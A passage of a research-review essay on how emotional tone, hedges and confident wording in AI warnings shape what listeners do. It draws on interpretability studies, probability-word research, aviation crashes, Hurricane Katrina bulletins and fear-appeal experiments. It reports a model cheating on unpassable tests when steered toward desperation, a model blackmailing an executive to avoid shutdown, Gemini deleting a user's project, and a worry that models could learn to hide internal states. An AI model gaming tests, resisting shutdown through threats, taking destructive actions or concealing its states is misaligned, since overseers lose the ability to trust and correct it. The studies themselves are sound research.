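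One example among the printed replies suggests that a model can give a firmer warning while expressing less emotion. A user said they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listened. Before post-training, the model said it was honored by the user's trust and expressed concern, but proposed helping them feel understood while "maintaining our special connection". After post-training, it told the user plainly that it was concerned and called the isolation one of several "warning signs I can't ignore".

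Nothing in the study links these changes to a manipulation penalty. Post-training combines many kinds of data and reward, and the researchers compared the model only before and after the whole process. They suggest that post-training may have moved the model away from both flattery and defensive hostility, which would explain the drops in enthusiasm and spite without any penalty for expressing alarm.

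### Composed text and hidden desperation

A model's answer can sound calm even when the process that produced it was not. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. While the model worked, they "steered" it by adding an emotion vector to its activations or subtracting one. The rate of cheating on the tests rose from about 5% when they subtracted the "desperate" vector to about 70% when they added it.

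One task required the model to sum a list of numbers impossibly fast. Without steering, it cheated in 30% of attempts. Adding a moderate amount of the "desperate" vector made it cheat every time, yet in a printed example its reasoning was methodical and showed no emotion. Subtracting the "calm" vector by the same amount also made it cheat every time, but produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." In a separate test, where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, adding the "desperate" vector made its reasoning frantic. So desperation did not always appear in the text when it influenced what the model did.

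The researchers warn that training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to conceal them, a habit that could spread to other forms of dishonesty. This is a conjecture, because they didn't train a model to suppress anything, and steering is an artificial intervention. They did find that the model represents "deflected" emotion, as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry. This finding makes masking more plausible, but it doesn't show that a training penalty would produce it.

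If a manipulation penalty caused masking, the overdose patient would get a mild answer even though the "afraid" vector was active. A developer might detect this by raising the dose and checking whether the vector responds while the answer's wording stays the same. If the penalty also weakened the internal response, this comparison would reveal nothing, and the model might be worse at recognizing danger. Sofroniew and colleagues raise a similar concern about suppressing all negative emotion representations, though they didn't test that either.

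### Gemma's distress

One experiment trained a model to express less emotion, and internal measures of its emotion fell too. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied distress in Gemma, Google's family of open models. They gave models tasks, many of them impossible number puzzles, and repeatedly told the models that their answers were wrong. Another language model rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. Over eight turns, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma reached at least 5 in more than 70% of conversations, and its responses sometimes degenerated into apologies and sad faces. The other models reached that score less than 1% of the time, except for Google's Gemini models, which also showed distress.

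The researchers fixed most of this with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They used 280 pairs, each with a calm response and a frustrated response to a number puzzle. Across all the tests, the share of responses scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss on benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning or emotional understanding.

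Two checks suggest that the training did more than change the wording. Training only layers 40 onwards, near the model's output, barely helped, whereas training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all of them. Soligo and colleagues also measured how strongly each layer pointed towards about 1,200 emotion words. When both versions of Gemma read the same frustrated text, these scores were much lower in the retrained one, with negative emotions peaking at about 0.5 standard deviations above normal, compared with about 1.5 in the original.

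This is evidence against simple masking, at least in Gemma, but it isn't conclusive. The method relies on emotion words to detect emotion, so it could miss a state that the model represents in some other way. Hidden emotion is also hard to measure with other methods. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a detector that identified a character's hidden emotion in 76% of held-out dialogues, compared with about 7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. Soligo and colleagues also caution that more capable models might be better at hiding emotion than Gemma, whose breakdowns were often incoherent.

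The experiment dealt with a model's distress over its own failures, which is different from a warning to someone else. But although the training pairs contained only number puzzles, the retrained model also expressed less negative emotion in open conversations where another model tried to provoke anger, fear, depression and frustration. Training against alarming language in one setting might similarly affect warnings in another. The scale for fear in those conversations also listed hedging as a sign of fear, so a developer who turned it into a penalty would discourage a model from admitting doubt as well as from sounding afraid.

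Post-training doesn't always mute emotion. Before post-training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) expressed broadly similar amounts of distress when continuing the same conversations. Post-training increased the distress Gemma expressed and reduced it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues couldn't identify the cause because they had no access to the details of Gemma's post-training.

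### Reassurance that minimizes

A model can also understate a serious problem by sounding too positive. In *Incongruent Positivity*, a paper for a 2026 conference on social media, Almajed and ALdayel compared the highest-ranked human reply to each of 745 Reddit posts with a reply from a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They classed posts from forums on grief and stress as severe concerns, and posts from forums on relationships and general advice as mild ones.

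Annotators looked for replies that dismissed the person's concern or minimized it with generic advice. For example, a reply to someone too burned out to study might minimize the problem by saying that everyone goes through this and suggesting they drink more water. The table gives the percentage of replies with each fault.

| Fault | Human, mild concern | Model, mild concern | Human, severe concern | Model, severe concern |
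|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | 11.9% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 15.4% |
| Minimizing | 56.8% | 19.4% | 26.8% | 33.0% |

The model did better than people on mild concerns, where annotators more often found its replies comforting. But it dismissed and minimized severe concerns more than mild ones, while people did the opposite.

These results come from a very small model and depend on difficult judgements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the annotators' agreement on these faults was 0.88 for mild concerns but only 0.31 for severe ones. The posts were also about emotional distress, where the right response may be to acknowledge someone's pain, whereas a person who has overdosed needs to hear about the danger and what to do.

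Almajed and ALdayel's fine-tuning experiment suggests that adding emotion alone doesn't solve the problem. They trained two somewhat larger models on supportive replies with either weak or strong emotional reactions. The models trained on strong reactions minimized problems more often, while training on weak reactions produced more replies with none of the faults. The result is tentative because an automatic classifier of modest accuracy labelled the replies, but it makes sense that a warm reply can minimize a problem as easily as a cold one.

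None of this involved a manipulation penalty, but a penalty on alarming language could make the problem worse by favoring a soothing reply over a serious one with about the same task reward.

### The case for restraint

Developers have good reasons to limit how much emotion their models display. When an assistant tells someone "I'm terrified for you", it claims a feeling that nobody has established it can have. A listener who believes the claim may see the assistant as a frightened friend and give its advice more weight than the evidence deserves. Anthropic warns in its summary that attributing human emotions to models can lead to "misplaced trust or over-attachment", though it offers no measurements of either. The reply that proposed preserving a "special connection" with an isolated user shows how emotional language could encourage dependence.

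Sofroniew and colleagues' steering experiments give another reason for restraint, because two emotional versions of a model served a user worse than the composed, unsteered version did. The user believed their paintings predicted disasters and had become scared to paint them. The unsteered model explained how coincidences can mislead people, proposed a way to test the belief, and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. When the researchers added the "loving" vector, the model called the paintings a "profound gift" and ended with a heart. When they subtracted the "calm" vector, it swore at the user, said they were having a breakdown, and demanded in capitals that they see a psychiatrist right now.

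Emotional displays can also cause trouble in ordinary work. Soligo and colleagues cite a report of Gemini deleting an entire project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. A developer who saw such behavior would reasonably want a calmer model, and penalizing emotional language might seem the obvious way to get one.

These arguments apply mainly to emotion that a model presents as its own. They give much less reason to remove severity or urgency from a description of someone else's situation. "This can destroy your liver, and you need to go now" makes no claim about the assistant's feelings. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, a user was sure that their weeks of sharp chest pains were nothing to worry about. Sonnet 4.5 began by saying that it needed "to be direct" and that such pains required proper attention, without professing any fear. A detector that flags only professed feelings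 would not flag that answer, but one that flags everything likely to frighten the user would push the policy towards agreeing that the pains were probably nothing.

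## How listeners read hedges and confident statements

A user who is told that their chest pains are "probably nothing" has to decide how much risk "probably" implies. The last step of the argument against the penalty depends on how people interpret such wording. Psychologists have studied this with human speakers for more than half a century, and experiments with language models are now adding to their results.

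### What people take the words to mean

People agree fairly well on the order of common probability words, but less well on the numbers. Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies covering 52 expressions and found broad agreement between groups on most of them. The main exception was "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that some respondents put it near zero and others near 50%. The average was about 37%, but few respondents seem to have meant that number.

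A policy that replaces "liver damage is likely" with "liver damage is possible" will lower readers' estimates by different amounts, because some will take "possible" to mean a remote risk and others an even chance. Petridis and colleagues cite two studies in which people varied more in the numbers they gave for negative phrases, such as "unlikely", than for positive ones.

Official definitions of hedges only partly help readers interpret them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, reserves "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%. David Budescu and his colleagues found that readers of its reports took such phrases to mean less extreme probabilities than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase reduced the gap.

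Phrases that convey similar probabilities can also lead to different decisions. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed that some phrases direct attention to an outcome happening and others to its not happening. People were more willing to recommend a medical treatment with "some possibility" of helping than one whose benefit was "quite uncertain", although they gave the two phrases similar probabilities. "There's some chance you need a hospital" and "it isn't certain that you need a hospital" may likewise express the same doubt but encourage different choices, a difference that a detector would miss if it accepted any hedge.

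Listeners sometimes allow for politeness when they interpret a hedge. Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert found that people told they would "possibly" develop an illness judged it more probable when the illness was deafness than when it was insomnia. Some took "possibly" as a tactful way of breaking bad news. This suggests that readers could see through a softened warning. But they have to know the news is bad before they can suspect softening, and "large doses may affect the body" is vague about the harm as well as its likelihood.

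### Do models use the same scale?

Even an appropriate hedge can mislead if the model and the reader attach different probabilities to it. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the probabilities that models and 123 people attached to 17 phrases. GPT-3.5's estimates differed significantly from people's on 11 phrases and GPT-4's on 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 percentage points for "likely" and 10 for "unlikely", but the medians matched for "almost certain" and "about even". *'Probably' doesn't mean the same thing to your AI* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance when the reader takes it to mean 65%.

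Petridis and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion with 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times what probability each of 11 words or phrases expressed. The models' average ratings put the words in the same order as people's ratings did, and were close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average. The models also rated "unlikely" and "improbable" somewhat higher than people did.

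The newer models may be better, but the two studies also used different standards. Tang and colleagues tested each phrase for a statistically significant difference, and they counted GPT-3.5's difference on "probable" even though the medians were only 5 points apart. Petridis and colleagues looked mainly at how closely the models' average curve followed the human one. A model can follow that curve well and still differ measurably on many words.

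Both studies mainly asked models to interpret words, which is easier than using them well. Liu and Cohan found that a model's choice of hedge was only loosely related to its internal confidence. A model could therefore interpret "likely" as people do and still apply it to the wrong claims.

### When careless hedges helped

In one experiment, hedges led people to better decisions even though the researchers had placed the hedges at random. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people couldn't answer unaided. All participants could look things up, but one group worked without AI while the others also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four.

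For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but I would guess". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so the hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were right.

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
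|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | n/a | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and raised their accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Defenders of a penalty can point out that even hedging unrelated to the evidence protected people from an unreliable system.

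Much of the benefit seems to have come from participants trusting the whole system less, which helped because the system was wrong half the time. In the group with first-person hedges, participants got 75.7% of questions right when the system's answer was hedged and 73.6% when it was not, compared with 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges.

A more accurate assistant would leave less room for this benefit. In the same group, a hedge on a particular answer lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If people always reacted that way, random hedges on an AI that is right with probability *q* would stop helping when

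3.0*q* = 8.4(1 − *q*)

which gives *q* = 74%. The corresponding figures for impersonal hedges, a loss of 11.7 points and a gain of 15.2, put the limit at 57%. These limits are rough, since they rest on an exploratory analysis of eight questions. They also leave out the general caution that hedges created, which didn't reduce accuracy on the questions the AI got right. But they show why a result from an AI that is right half the time can't be carried over to one that is right nine times in ten.

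Participants who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, while those who saw impersonal hedges were not. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons found something similar with human advisers. People preferred advisers who seemed confident, but they didn't rate advisers lower for giving uncertain advice, such as the probability that a team would win. An assistant may therefore lose less trust by describing the uncertainty in the evidence than by expressing doubt about itself. Training with a detector that rewards any hedge would not favor one kind over the other.

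Kim and colleagues also asked the participants who saw hedges why the AI expressed uncertainty. Of 186 people, 102 thought it had trouble with the particular question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few gave reasons unrelated to the question, such as avoiding liability or a rule against giving medical advice "without a caveat". Readers who think a hedge is only a legal precaution have good reason to ignore it, and their belief would be correct more often if a training penalty encouraged reflexive hedges.

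### What the model knows and what the reader learns

Kim and colleagues measured how hedges affected people's decisions. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) instead tested how well 301 people could tell which answers to trust. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

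The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing, and tended to overestimate how often the models were right. The explanations therefore left out most of the useful information about reliability that the internal probabilities contained.

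The researchers then had the models write explanations in three lengths that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Each question appeared about equally often in each style, so the wording didn't depend on the model's internal confidence. Participants were still much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and they were most confident when the model wrote "I am sure".

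This comes close to directly testing what happens when wording no longer reflects the evidence. Participants' AUROC averaged 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers that gave only the confidence phrase. Both are slightly below the figures for ordinary explanations, although the comparison is between different groups of people. Participants got little information from ordinary explanations and slightly less when the wording was arbitrary.

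Steyvers and colleagues simulated matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the responses in which the phrase happened to suit the model's internal probability. In that subset, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they were with ordinary explanations. The researchers chose the cut-offs for "low", "medium" and "high" after collecting the data, which could make the result look better than it is, but they report that moving the cut-offs made little difference.

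Longer explanations also made participants more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model learns to add paragraphs of qualifications, the extra length might therefore restore some of the confidence that the hedges took away.

Matched wording helped participants judge the AI, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, they got 51% right, compared with 52% for the model. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

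This seems to conflict with the nine-point gain that Kim and colleagues found. The likely explanation is that learning an answer is doubtful helps people who can consult a better source. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, and 92.9% of those without AI did so. Steyvers and colleagues told participants, most of whom lacked expertise in the subjects, to rely on their own knowledge and the model's response.

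### Plain statements, friendly openings and other languages

A language model's wording also affects whether people check its answers. In Zhou, Hwang and colleagues' *Rel-A.I* (2024), participants in a trivia game saw a question and only the start of an AI's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's". They could rely on the hidden answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or say they would look it up later and score nothing. The published version, *REL-A.I* (2025), covers nine studies with 450 participants.

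In one experiment, participants relied on 95.2% of replies with a certainty marker and 9.6% of those with a strong hedge, such as "It could be". The experiment hid the answers themselves, so participants couldn't judge whether they sounded plausible, and wording mattered more than it usually would. But the gap is so large that training a model to switch from one kind of wording to the other would still change what many people do.

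Moving to plain statements would probably change readers' reliance much less. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) report in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that people rely on statements such as "The answer is" even more than on those with certainty markers. A penalty that removed only "definitely" would therefore leave readers about as willing to act on a warning as before.

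In the game, reliance also depended on more than confidence. People relied on the same kinds of wording more when the question was about mathematics than when it was about law. According to the published abstract, polite openings such as "I'm happy to help!" led people to rely on the AI 30% more. In the 2024 version, though, the 30% figure compares groups of participants who differed in how competent they found the friendly agent. The average effect of adding a greeting was 1.68%, so warmth does seem to matter, but by far less than 30%.

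Rathi and colleagues used the same game to compare languages. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and each person answered 30 questions in that language and 30 in English. Japanese speakers customarily hedge more, and the models tested also hedged more in Japanese. In GPT-4o's Japanese answers, 59% of the phrases expressing a level of confidence were hedges.

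Participants relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, perhaps because they had learned that a Japanese hedge is often just polite. If so, readers of Japanese as a group have adapted to how their language uses hedges, and English readers could likewise start to discount hedges if their assistants hedged everything.

However, they also relied more on certainty markers in Japanese (78.9%, compared with an average of 66.3% in English), so they may have been more willing to trust the AI in Japanese, whatever phrase it used. The 66.3% is far below the 95.2% in the earlier game, even though both studies used difficult geography questions. The phrases and participants differed, so comparisons within each study are more reliable than the absolute rates.

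### Learning how a speaker talks

People can learn that a particular speaker uses "might" or "probably" in an unusual way. Schuster and Degen (*I know what you're probably going to say*) exposed participants to speakers describing events of known probability. For an event with a 60% chance, a "confident" speaker always said "probably" and a "cautious" speaker always said "might". After a short exposure, participants expected each speaker to keep using the words the same way. Those who had heard the confident speaker, for instance, expected "probably" to cover a wider range of probabilities.

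*Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions* found that listeners can also form separate expectations for different speakers. Listeners differ in how much they adapt, and *Working memory updating modulates adaptation to speaker-specific use of uncertainty expressions* links those differences to how well they update what they hold in working memory. For medical warnings, it would be useful to know whether illness or fear makes adaptation harder.

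The trivia game suggests that people make similar adjustments for AI. Participants played with two agents that answered the same 30 geography questions. Both gave 20 moderately confident replies, such as "I think it's". One gave its other 10 with certainty markers, and the other gave them with strong hedges. The same people relied on moderate phrases about five points more when they came from the agent that usually sounded less sure. (The paper gives the rates as 49% and 54% in its text and as 52.4% and 57.4% in a table.)

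This partly supports the defenders. If a penalty made an assistant uniformly more cautious, its users might learn to give its "I think" more weight. But the adjustment was small compared with the effect of the wording, and participants were less willing to work with the less confident agent again (39.8%, compared with 74% for the confident one).

First impressions may also last. Zhou and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people who had used an overconfident system kept making poor decisions about when to rely on it, even after it became well calibrated. This gives developers a reason to correct overconfidence early. Users may also be slow to notice if an assistant that had hedged everything starts hedging only when it is unsure, though this is an extrapolation from studies of overconfidence.

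### What listeners can't recover

Schuster and Degen's cautious speaker still used different words for different probabilities. When someone says "probably" where others say "certainly", and "might" where others say "probably", listeners can easily learn, after a little practice, to read each phrase as one step more confident. If the speaker says "might" in all of these cases, listeners can't tell from the wording which claims are more likely to be true.

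Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. Suppose a listener hears a hedge and wants to know whether the evidence behind the claim is strong or weak. Then

odds of strong evidence after the hedge = odds before × P(hedge, if strong) / P(hedge, if weak)

If a speaker hedges 10% of strong claims and 90% of weak ones, the fraction is 1/9. A listener who began with even odds should think, after hearing a hedge, that there is a 10% chance the evidence is strong. If the speaker hedges everything, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The listener can then learn only the average from experience, as with the policy that worded every warning mildly.

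Policies may also end up somewhere in between. Suppose one hedges 90% of its strong claims and all of its weak ones. An unhedged claim is still certain to be strong, but a hedge should lower a listener's estimate of the chance of strong evidence only from 50% to about 47%. Careful listeners could make good use of the few unhedged claims, but they would not recognize most of the strong ones.

The rest of an answer can help listeners judge whether to rely on it. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. If an assistant hedged everything but cited a poisons guide, readers could still check the guide. Checking takes time and some ability to judge the source,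 and readers could skip it if they could trust a confident tone.

Even learning the average takes longer than the experiments might suggest, because participants could see the probabilities of the events that speakers described, while an assistant's user has to learn from outcomes. Suppose a user can't decide whether the assistant's hedged warnings come true 50% or 75% of the time. If 75% is correct, it takes about 23 warnings with known outcomes, on average, before the evidence favors it by 19 to 1. Many warnings never have a known outcome, since a person who gets treatment in time may not find out what would have happened without it.

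No published experiment seems to have tested how people adapt to an assistant that hedges everything. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study saw hedges that carried no information, but with only eight questions they had little chance to discover this. A good test would run for many rounds, reveal the outcome after each, and compare an assistant that understates its confidence by a consistent amount with one that uses the same hedge for every claim. Listeners should learn to interpret the first almost perfectly, but with the second they should improve only until they know its average accuracy.

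## What is lost when a true warning sounds mild

If an assistant words all its warnings alike, some people who need to go to hospital will stay at home, and others will go unnecessarily. Which mistake matters more depends on the consequences of each.

### When a warning is worth acting on

Suppose that acting on a warning costs *C* and prevents a harm of size *L*, which would otherwise happen with probability *p*. Acting saves *p* × *L* on average, so a person should act when

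*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose the burden of a hospital trip is 1 on some scale, and the harm it would prevent is 20. The person should then go if they think the risk is above 5%. If the true risk is 30% but the wording makes it sound like 4%, they stay at home. They avoid the burden of 1 but face an expected harm of 6, so they are worse off by 5. If the true risk is 2% but the wording makes it sound like 30%, they take on a burden of 1 to avoid an expected harm of 0.4, so they are worse off by 0.6. Understating the one true warning therefore does as much damage as about eight needless alarms.

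Many misreadings do no damage. A person who mistakes the 30% risk for 10% still goes. When the harm is grave enough, even a heavily hedged warning should make people act. If liver failure is a thousand times as bad as making the trip, the trip is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, and nearly any warning that says "may" implies a higher risk than that. Hedging the likelihood therefore matters least in the worst emergencies, as long as the listener knows how bad the harm would be.

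Vagueness about the harm is more dangerous. Someone who takes "may affect the body" to mean an upset stomach might put *L* at 3 instead of 20, which raises their threshold to 33%. They would stay at home even if they knew the risk was 30%.

Looking at a single decision also leaves out what people learn from earlier warnings. Suppose a person gets ten warnings over the years, one about a 30% risk and nine about 2% risks. The table adds the cost of the trips to the expected harm.

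| What the person does | Cost of trips | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts only on the serious warning | 1 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Acts on all ten | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Acts on none | 0 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

If all ten warnings sound alarming, a newcomer who believes them makes ten trips. Someone who has learned how seldom the alarms are justified knows that the average risk is 4.8%, just below the threshold, and sensibly ignores all ten, including the one that mattered. If all ten sound mild, a newcomer ignores them too. Uniform alarm and uniform mildness lead to about the same loss here, more than twice the loss from wording that distinguishes the warnings.

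The balance depends on the numbers. If the harm were set at 100, even a 2% risk would justify the trip, and all ten alarms would be good advice.

### Soft speech in the cockpit

Cockpit recorders have captured many warnings that people gave too softly. Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986), in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, coded 1,725 utterances from the transcripts of eight airline accidents. They scored utterances for "mitigation", their term for indirect and tentative speech. Crew members softened their requests to superiors more than their requests to subordinates. Across 62 proposals for action, those the captain didn't approve were more softly worded on average than those he did (p = 0.008). Crews were also more likely to drop a new topic when the speaker had raised it softly.

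This doesn't establish that soft wording caused the rejections. A first officer who doubts an idea will put it tentatively, and the captain may reject it because it is a poor idea. In that case, the tentative wording accurately conveyed the officer's doubt. The 62 proposals also came from only eight crews, but the statistical test treated them as independent. Goguen and colleagues recognized that accident transcripts couldn't show whether training in directness would help, and suggested testing such training in flight simulators.

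They also found that crew members spoke more directly once they knew they were in an emergency. A colleague who hears the change learns something from it even before working out what the words mean, which isn't possible if the speaker's tone never changes.

In one of the eight accidents, in January 1982, an Air Florida jet crashed into the Potomac River in Washington after taking off with snow and ice on it and a frozen indicator that gave a false reading of engine power. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Communication* includes an analysis, written with Judith Orasanu, of what the crew said. While the plane waited, the first officer pointed out hanging ice and icicles, called de-icing "a losing battle" and suggested another check. The captain answered that they were about to go. During the takeoff run, the first officer said the engine readings didn't seem right. When the captain disagreed,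 the first officer wavered, saying "maybe it is" and then "I don't know".

He may have been as unsure about the readings as he sounded. But by the rule above he didn't need to be sure. Abandoning a takeoff usually does far less harm than a crash, so even a modest chance that the engines lacked power was a reason to stop. He told the captain he doubted the readings, but he never mentioned the danger or proposed stopping.

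Fischer's studies suggest this way of speaking is common. In an early round, 63 captains and 81 first officers from three US airlines read eight descriptions of a colleague's error and wrote down what they would say. Commands made up 36% of the captains' requests and 10% of the first officers'. First officers most often used a strong hint (27%), which names a problem or a goal but not an action. Fischer and Orasanu (1999) give an example from a scenario with a storm on the radar: "That return at 25 miles looks mean."

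*Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, Fischer's final report on the project, adds that captains and first officers both became more direct as the risk rose, but US first officers still mostly hinted. Among 376 European pilots, first officers gave commands more often than their American counterparts, and one group relied mainly on commands when the risk was high. Hinting is therefore partly a convention, which training might change.

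In the same report, another 63 US pilots rated how well different phrasings would work. Even in high-risk situations, they rated commands below statements of shared obligation, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now", which complicates the case for bluntness. They also rated hints well. Adding a reason made any phrasing seem more effective without changing how direct it seemed.

These are opinions about written sentences, and a captain busy with a takeoff may miss a hint that he would notice if asked to rate it. Still, the phrasing the pilots preferred includes "I think", and it works because it also states the action and the time. The pilots' ratings suggest that little would be lost if a policy penalized for "you must go to hospital now" learned to write "you need to get to a hospital now, because the damage starts before you feel ill". It would be much more worrying if the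 policy learned to hint.

### "Priority" and "emergency"

*Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a crash in which the choice of a single word mattered. On January 25, 1990, Avianca flight 52 was flying from Colombia to Kennedy Airport in New York. Because of bad weather, controllers kept it circling on three occasions, for a total of 77 minutes.

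The first officer then radioed, "I think we need priority." He added that the plane could wait only about five more minutes, and that it could no longer reach Boston, its alternate airport, because "we run out of fuel now." The controller who arranged the next stage of the flight missed the part about Boston and the fuel, and passed on only that the plane could wait five minutes. Controllers handled the plane routinely for the next half hour.

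After a failed attempt to land, the captain told the first officer to tell the tower that they were in an emergency. The first officer told the tower that they were running out of fuel, and assured the captain that he had passed the message on. When a controller proposed taking the plane 15 miles out before turning it back, and asked whether its fuel allowed that, the first officer replied, "I guess so, thank you very much." About six minutes later the engines began to fail. Of the 158 people on board, 73 died.

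None of the controllers who heard remarks like "We're running out of fuel" took them for an emergency call, even though that sentence contains no hedge. They told investigators that they would have responded immediately to "Mayday", "pan, pan, pan" or "emergency", but that "priority" didn't require any specific response. A model penalized for manipulative-sounding language may therefore lose something even if it switches to plain statements, because listeners who expect a stronger word in a real emergency may not act without it.

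The accident isn't a clear example of timidity, though. Boeing's bulletins and Avianca's own procedures used "priority" for low fuel, and an Avianca captain testified that the airline's instructors had learned from Boeing's training to think "priority" and "emergency" meant the same to controllers. The first officer may well have believed he had used the stronger word. The NTSB attributed much of the failure to communicate to the crew's limited English and unfamiliarity with standard terms. It named that failure and the crew's poor fuel management as the probable cause, and listed bad traffic management, wind, fatigue and stress among the other factors. Better wording might have saved the flight, but an earlier decision to go to Boston might have saved it too.

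Investigators also asked whether pilots avoid the word "emergency" because they may have to write a report after using it. Officials confirmed that a report was required but said that no pilot would face unwarranted action for declaring an emergency. Nothing indicates that the reporting requirement influenced the Avianca crew. Even so, it resembles a small style-sensitive penalty, since a pilot who uses the strong word has to write a report even when the word is right.

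### A forecast without hedges

On the morning of August 28, 2005, the New Orleans office of the US National Weather Service issued a strongly worded bulletin about Hurricane Katrina. The agency's *Service Assessment Hurricane Katrina* (2006) prints it in full. The forecasters wrote that most of the area would be "uninhabitable for weeks", that at least half of well-built homes would lose roofs and walls, and that people exposed to the wind would face "certain death if struck" by debris. A detector that reacted to certain or alarming language would have flagged nearly every line.

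Less than an hour later the mayor ordered the first mandatory evacuation in the city's history. The evacuation rate was near 80%. The National Weather Service concluded that the bulletin had been "highly effective" in reinforcing what emergency managers were telling people.

That conclusion is hard to check because the agency was assessing its own work and the bulletin was only one of many reasons to leave. A hurricane warning was already in force, overnight forecasts had predicted a storm surge of up to 25 feet, and the mayor's order followed the bulletin almost immediately. Nobody knows how many people would have left if the forecasters had described the same damage more calmly.

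The bulletin was largely accurate. University of Georgia Extension (2018) published a recollection by a meteorologist who calls it "spot on", and a local news report, WBRZ's *The urgent warning before Katrina that changed weather forecasts*, also praises its accuracy, though neither checks the predictions one by one. The area was devastated and the power did fail, but the bulletin was about wind, and Katrina's winds fell from an estimated peak of 175 mph to about 125 mph at landfall. Water came over and through the levees and covered about 80% of New Orleans. The bulletin didn't mention the levees. A separate advisory that afternoon said that some "could be overtopped", which was milder than the bulletin's emphatic language about the wind.

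The hedge may have been correct, since nobody knew the levees would fail. But adding a sentence about what 15 feet of water would do to the city would not have overstated anything.

In the days before the bulletin, the office's language grew more forceful as the evidence grew stronger. On August 26, its forecasters advised emergency managers to monitor the storm and explained how uncertain forecasts are two or three days ahead. On August 27, they wrote that the place of landfall was still somewhat uncertain but that the surge could reach 18 feet. By the next morning, they wrote "catastrophic hurricane expected". The bulletin itself came from a template that the Tampa office had developed in the 1990s, so people had chosen the words without time pressure and saved them for a storm severe enough to warrant them.

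Specific advice also seems to have helped further inland. The Weather Service's office in Jackson, Mississippi, stressed the risk of tornadoes and wind damage, and Neshoba County recommended in response that people leave their mobile homes before the morning of August 29. Tornadoes destroyed mobile homes there that day, and the county's emergency director said that the decision had "undoubtedly" saved lives. His judgement is plausible, but it is better evidence for telling people about a danger and what to do than for using a frightening tone.

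According to WBRZ, forecasters have since worked with social scientists to write warnings that focus on people, property and likely damage. This wording includes the size of the harm, which readers need to apply the decision rule.

### Experiments with frightening messages

Researchers can randomly assign people to a mild or a frightening message, so a difference in response must come from the message. Most of this work concerns "fear appeals", messages that use a threat to change behavior. The research supports a modest benefit for what people feel and intend, but provides much less evidence about what they do.

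*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions and made people more likely to look for information and talk to others. Only one study measured behavior. In it, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many got vaccinated.

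*When information security depends on font size*, a study of computer security warnings, divided about 1,500 people into five groups. Those who saw a conspicuous warning with a strong threat reported more fear and a stronger intention to protect themselves than those who saw an inconspicuous warning with a weak threat. The effects were small, and the group a person was in explained only about 2% of the variation in intentions. Because the strong threat also looked more conspicuous, this comparison can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the typography.

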